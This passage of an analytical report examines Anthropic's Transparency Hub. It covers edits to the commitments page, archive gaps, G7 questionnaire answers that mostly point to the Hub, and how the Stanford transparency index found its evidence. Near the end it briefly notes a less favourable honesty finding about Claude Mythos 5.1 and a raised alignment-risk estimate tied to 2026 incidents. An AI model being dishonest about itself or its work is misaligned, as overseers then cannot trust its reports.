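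Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied to the posts that "This isn't a change in substance," adding that it had caused some confusion and that the company was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech reported that Clark had explained the removal as unintentional, but he doesn't say that in the words it quotes. Anthropic also sent TechCrunch a statement some hours after the article appeared. The company said that it remained committed to the pledges, that the Hub's content still reflected its progress on them, and that it would add a section "directly citing where our progress aligns".

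Clark's point about substance is plausible. The copy labelled November 2024 has passages on sharing information about risks and on studying discrimination, two of the subjects the Midas Project was worried about. But the 2023 commitments don't appear in the line under any of its subjects. If the page was arranged the same way in February 2025, deleting the entry in the list at the bottom would have removed the page's only mention of these commitments by name.

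Anthropic put the White House commitments back on the list. They are item 4 of 8 in both the copy labelled November 2024 and the version of 28 August 2025. The first copy probably dates from the Hub's launch or later, because it has the Transparency Hub's name at the top and a link to Platform Security at the bottom. The commitments went missing at about the time of the launch, so this copy most likely shows the page after Anthropic restored them. It is unclear whether the July 2026 version still lists them.

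Neither the August 2025 version nor the July 2026 version has the promised section on the 2023 commitments or names them under any subject. Anthropic may have considered the restored entry enough, but in the archived copies that entry is only a title and does not show where the company's progress "aligns" with the commitments.

The Midas Project originally described the episode in its thread on X. The group also records policy changes on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher's later article links to Watchtower's analyses of the FCF and the new RSP but does not mention the missing commitments. Readers mostly depend on press reports that quote the thread and Anthropic's replies for this episode.

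### How well can readers trace the edits?

The "last updated" labels are not reliable. The copy of the commitments page labelled 19 November 2024 mentions the later Economic Index, and a version of the data page labelled 29 January 2026 links to the DSA overview dated February 2026. In both cases the text is newer than the label, so it is safer to treat a label as the earliest possible date for the wording under it.

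Anthropic also keeps archives by half-year, and these work fairly well on the data page. By July 2026, Anthropic had linked to copies for all three earlier half-years, so new figures do not erase old ones. The copies also preserve the text around the figures, but they don't mark what changed.

The archives of the commitments page are newer and less complete. The August 2025 version has no archive links, while the July 2026 version has three, for January to June 2025, July to December 2025 and January to June 2026. The text of the third link wrongly repeats the dates of the second. No archive covers 2024, so the Hub doesn't include the page as first published that November.

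One archived copy per half-year is also too few to catch a short-lived change. The White House commitments disappeared in the first half of 2025, but the copy that probably belongs to that period, labelled November 2024, lists them as item 4. A reader who checked only the archives would not learn that they had been missing.

Anthropic keeps better records of changes to some of the documents that the Hub summarises. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a dated list of corrections, and both of the Hub's pages link to a separate page of updates on the RSP. Even a short list on the Hub, with one dated line for each edit, would have shown readers when the promise about user data changed and when the White House commitments came back.

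## Is the Hub now the one place to find Anthropic's disclosures?

Anthropic routinely refers outsiders to the Hub when they ask about its safety practices, but researchers who assess the company have found most of their evidence on other pages. At launch, Anthropic said it aimed to meet many documentation requirements through one framework. It tried this less than two months later, when it filled in a long questionnaire for the G7.

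### The G7 questionnaire

The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima process, the G7 initiative behind the code of conduct that Anthropic cites throughout its Voluntary Commitments page. Companies answer questions about how they manage AI risks, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers. The OECD has published the same answers from Anthropic on two of its websites. The copy on its AI website, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025, and the copy on its separate transparency site (Anthropic, 2025) is dated 22 April.

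Of the 39 answers, 36 refer to the Hub:

| Type of answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Only points to the Hub | 29 |
| Points to the Hub and another Anthropic page or document | 4 |
| Points to the Hub and adds some information | 3 |
| Does not mention the Hub | 3 |

For example, when asked how it defines and classifies risks, Anthropic wrote "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub" and added only where on the Hub to find it. One of the three answers that don't refer to the Hub is just "yes", in response to whether Anthropic uses incident reports to help identify risks. In another, about staff training, Anthropic wrote that all staff learn about the RSP when they join. The July 2026 version of the Voluntary Commitments page doesn't mention this training, so on this point the OECD report is more informative than the page it mostly points to.

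Answering this way saves Anthropic a lot of writing. Six of the answers rely on one subject, "Internal and External Risk Assessments", so the company can describe its testing once and keep that description up to date. It is also less likely to give the G7 and another body slightly different accounts.

Readers who want to know what Anthropic told the G7 in 2025 have a harder time because the report links to the live Hub, not to dated copies. Most of the links open the whole Voluntary Commitments page, where readers have to find the right subject by name. By July 2026, Anthropic had renamed five of the 14 subjects that the report mentions.

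Most of the new names are easy to recognise, but one change affects Anthropic's answer about insider threats. The questionnaire covers whether a company has a program to detect such threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak its secrets. Anthropic referred readers to a subject called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". It has since shortened the name to "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and the July 2026 page doesn't mention insider threats. The Hub's archived copy for January to June 2025 may still have the older text, but the OECD report doesn't link to it.

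Other answers point to text that doesn't address the question, at least in the July 2026 version. Asked whether it keeps internal records of how it responds to incidents, Anthropic pointed to "Post-Deployment Monitoring", which lists ways to report a problem but doesn't cover record-keeping. For two questions about the UN Sustainable Development Goals, it pointed to "Public Benefit Research and Support", which doesn't mention them.

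### What the Stanford index relied on

A better test of the Hub is whether outsiders can use it to find what they want to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator if it disclosed the relevant information. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use.

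The researchers asked companies to submit their own transparency reports. For Anthropic and five other companies, they gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and checking each item by hand. Anthropic still took part to some extent, since Stanford CRFM's published scoring sheet includes many of the company's replies.

The scores on that sheet add up to 46 out of 100, a little above the average of about 41, far below IBM's 95, and five points lower than Anthropic's score in 2024. Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators, so the fall doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive. They also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

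The sheet includes the evidence for each point, so it is possible to count how often the scorers cited the Hub:

| Evidence cited | Points |
|---|---|
| The Hub alone | 3 |
| The Hub and a system card, sometimes with other pages | 6 |
| The Hub and other pages, but no system card | 2 |
| A system card, but not the Hub | 8 |
| Neither | 27 |

The three points that depend on the Hub alone are for ban statistics, for acknowledging that Claude's text has no watermark, and for a list of commitments to governments. The ban statistics are the best argument for the Hub, because the scorers cited no other source for them. The point for commitments is more doubtful, because Stanford CRFM requires an exhaustive list and the White House commitments temporarily disappeared from Anthropic's list earlier in 2025.

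The 27 points in the last row come from many places. The scorers found Claude's system prompt (its standing instructions) in the developer release notes, the rules for free researcher access in the Help Center, and figures on which countries use Claude in the Economic Index. They used a separate report on Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for the measures that protect model weights from theft.

This count probably understates the Hub's usefulness. A citation shows only where the scorers found something, and the Hub repeats some of what is in the system cards. By July 2026, Anthropic also mentioned the release notes, the researcher program and the Economic Index on its Voluntary Commitments page, so a patient reader could have found them by starting there.

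A better-organised site would not have helped with many of the points that Anthropic missed. Anthropic received only three of the 34 points on the resources used to build its models. For 23 of those indicators, including the size of its training data and the energy used in training, it told the scorers that the information was proprietary. By contrast, Anthropic's high score on the White House commitments in 2024 suggested that its disclosures were more often hard to find than missing. But the two studies cover different subjects, and the White House had not asked companies to publish their training data or energy use.

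### Did the White House study use the Hub?

Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence from before the end of 2024, when the Hub did not yet have its present name. They could have used the commitments page, which was about six weeks old at that point.

Two authors independently scored every company yes or no on each of the 30 items and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores. The whole team then settled the rest.

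In a version of the paper shortened for an academic conference, Anthropic has 24 points, or 80%, which is one point fewer than in the other version and one point behind OpenAI. Four of those points are for watermarking audio and images. Anthropic received them by default because it didn't make models that produce either.

The team didn't cite the commitments page for any of Anthropic's scores in the conference version. It used model cards, the RSP, research posts and news announcements as evidence. For instance, it credited Anthropic with an insider threat program based on a passage in the RSP. It recorded "No relevant evidence found" for advancing privacy, although the commitments page had a section on security and privacy. That section may not have met the researchers' criteria, but they don't discuss it.

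Even so, Wang and colleagues praised the page as a good example for other companies. They liked that Anthropic listed "every commitment they have made" and linked them to its actions, but cautioned that this did not show whether those actions were good enough.

The researchers also list the White House commitments among the overlapping sets that Anthropic had matched to its practices, but the surviving copies of the page don't show that match. They may have described the page loosely or seen an earlier version that included it.

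### Where the other disclosures are

In July 2026, Anthropic directed readers of the Voluntary Commitments page to a range of other documents and sites:

| Document or site | What Anthropic publishes there | What is on the commitments page |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results, limitations and training information | A description; the Model Report has summaries |
| Risk Reports | Threat models, safeguards in use, the overall level of risk, and decisions on whether to continue development and deployment | A description |
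| RSP Updates | Past assessments of capabilities and safeguards, and future plans | A link with a one-line description |
| Trust Center | Security certificates and the findings of outside assessors | Several references and the name of one certificate |
| Privacy Center | Details of how Anthropic handles personal data | A short summary and a link |
| Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science blogs | Some of its research on emerging risks, such as AI that does AI research on its own | A reference to each blog |
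| Developer documentation | User guides, release notes and system prompts | References and a link |

The Risk Reports are probably the most important of these for anyone who wants to know how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are. They cover Anthropic's systems more broadly than a system card does and include its reasons for carrying on. Anthropic says independent outside parties review them.

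But they are easy to miss on the commitments page, where they are the second of seven items under "Public Report on AI Systems", the eleventh of 21 subjects. The "Related content" links at the bottom of the page go to RSP Updates, the Privacy Center, the Trust Center and the developer documentation, but not to the Risk Reports or the system cards.

It is less clear where incidents belong. The Voluntary Commitments page doesn't mention the 2026 incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, which is unsurprising because Anthropic began disclosing them on 30 July, a week after the page's date. But none of the page's subjects obviously covers them either. Anthropic describes how outsiders can report problems to it and how it shares information with other companies and government testers, but not where it publishes accounts of its own incidents. In the G7 questionnaire, Anthropic had answered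 a question about whether it reports incidents publicly by pointing to the subject on information sharing.

The Model Report mentions the incidents to explain the higher estimate of alignment risk, but only in the test results of the newer models. The page has no separate field for incidents.

Anthropic may also want to keep some discretion over what it discloses. In its replies on the 2025 scoring sheet, it told Stanford CRFM "We don't make any commitments about disclosing our issues", referring to security problems, though it kept the right to publish them. It argued that publishing them could show attackers its weak points. It later disclosed the 2026 incidents, but the reply suggests that readers shouldn't expect a complete list.

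### Is it better to link out?

There is a good case for a Hub that mostly links to other pages. Anthropic's disclosures have different readers, from a business that wants a security certificate to a researcher who wants the results of a bioweapons test, and one page with everything on it would suit few of them. Copying material also creates mistakes, like the misplaced paragraph in the Model Report's entry for Claude Fable 5.1. With links, Anthropic has only one authoritative text of each disclosure to maintain.

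Readers who rely on the Hub may not realise how much they are missing. Its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, omits the less favourable finding about the model's honesty.

The Hub is a fairly complete index, since its commitments page at least mentions most of the places where the Stanford scorers found their evidence. It does worse at making the most important documents easy to find. The links for further reading at the bottom of that page include the guide for software developers but not Anthropic's own assessment of how risky its models are.
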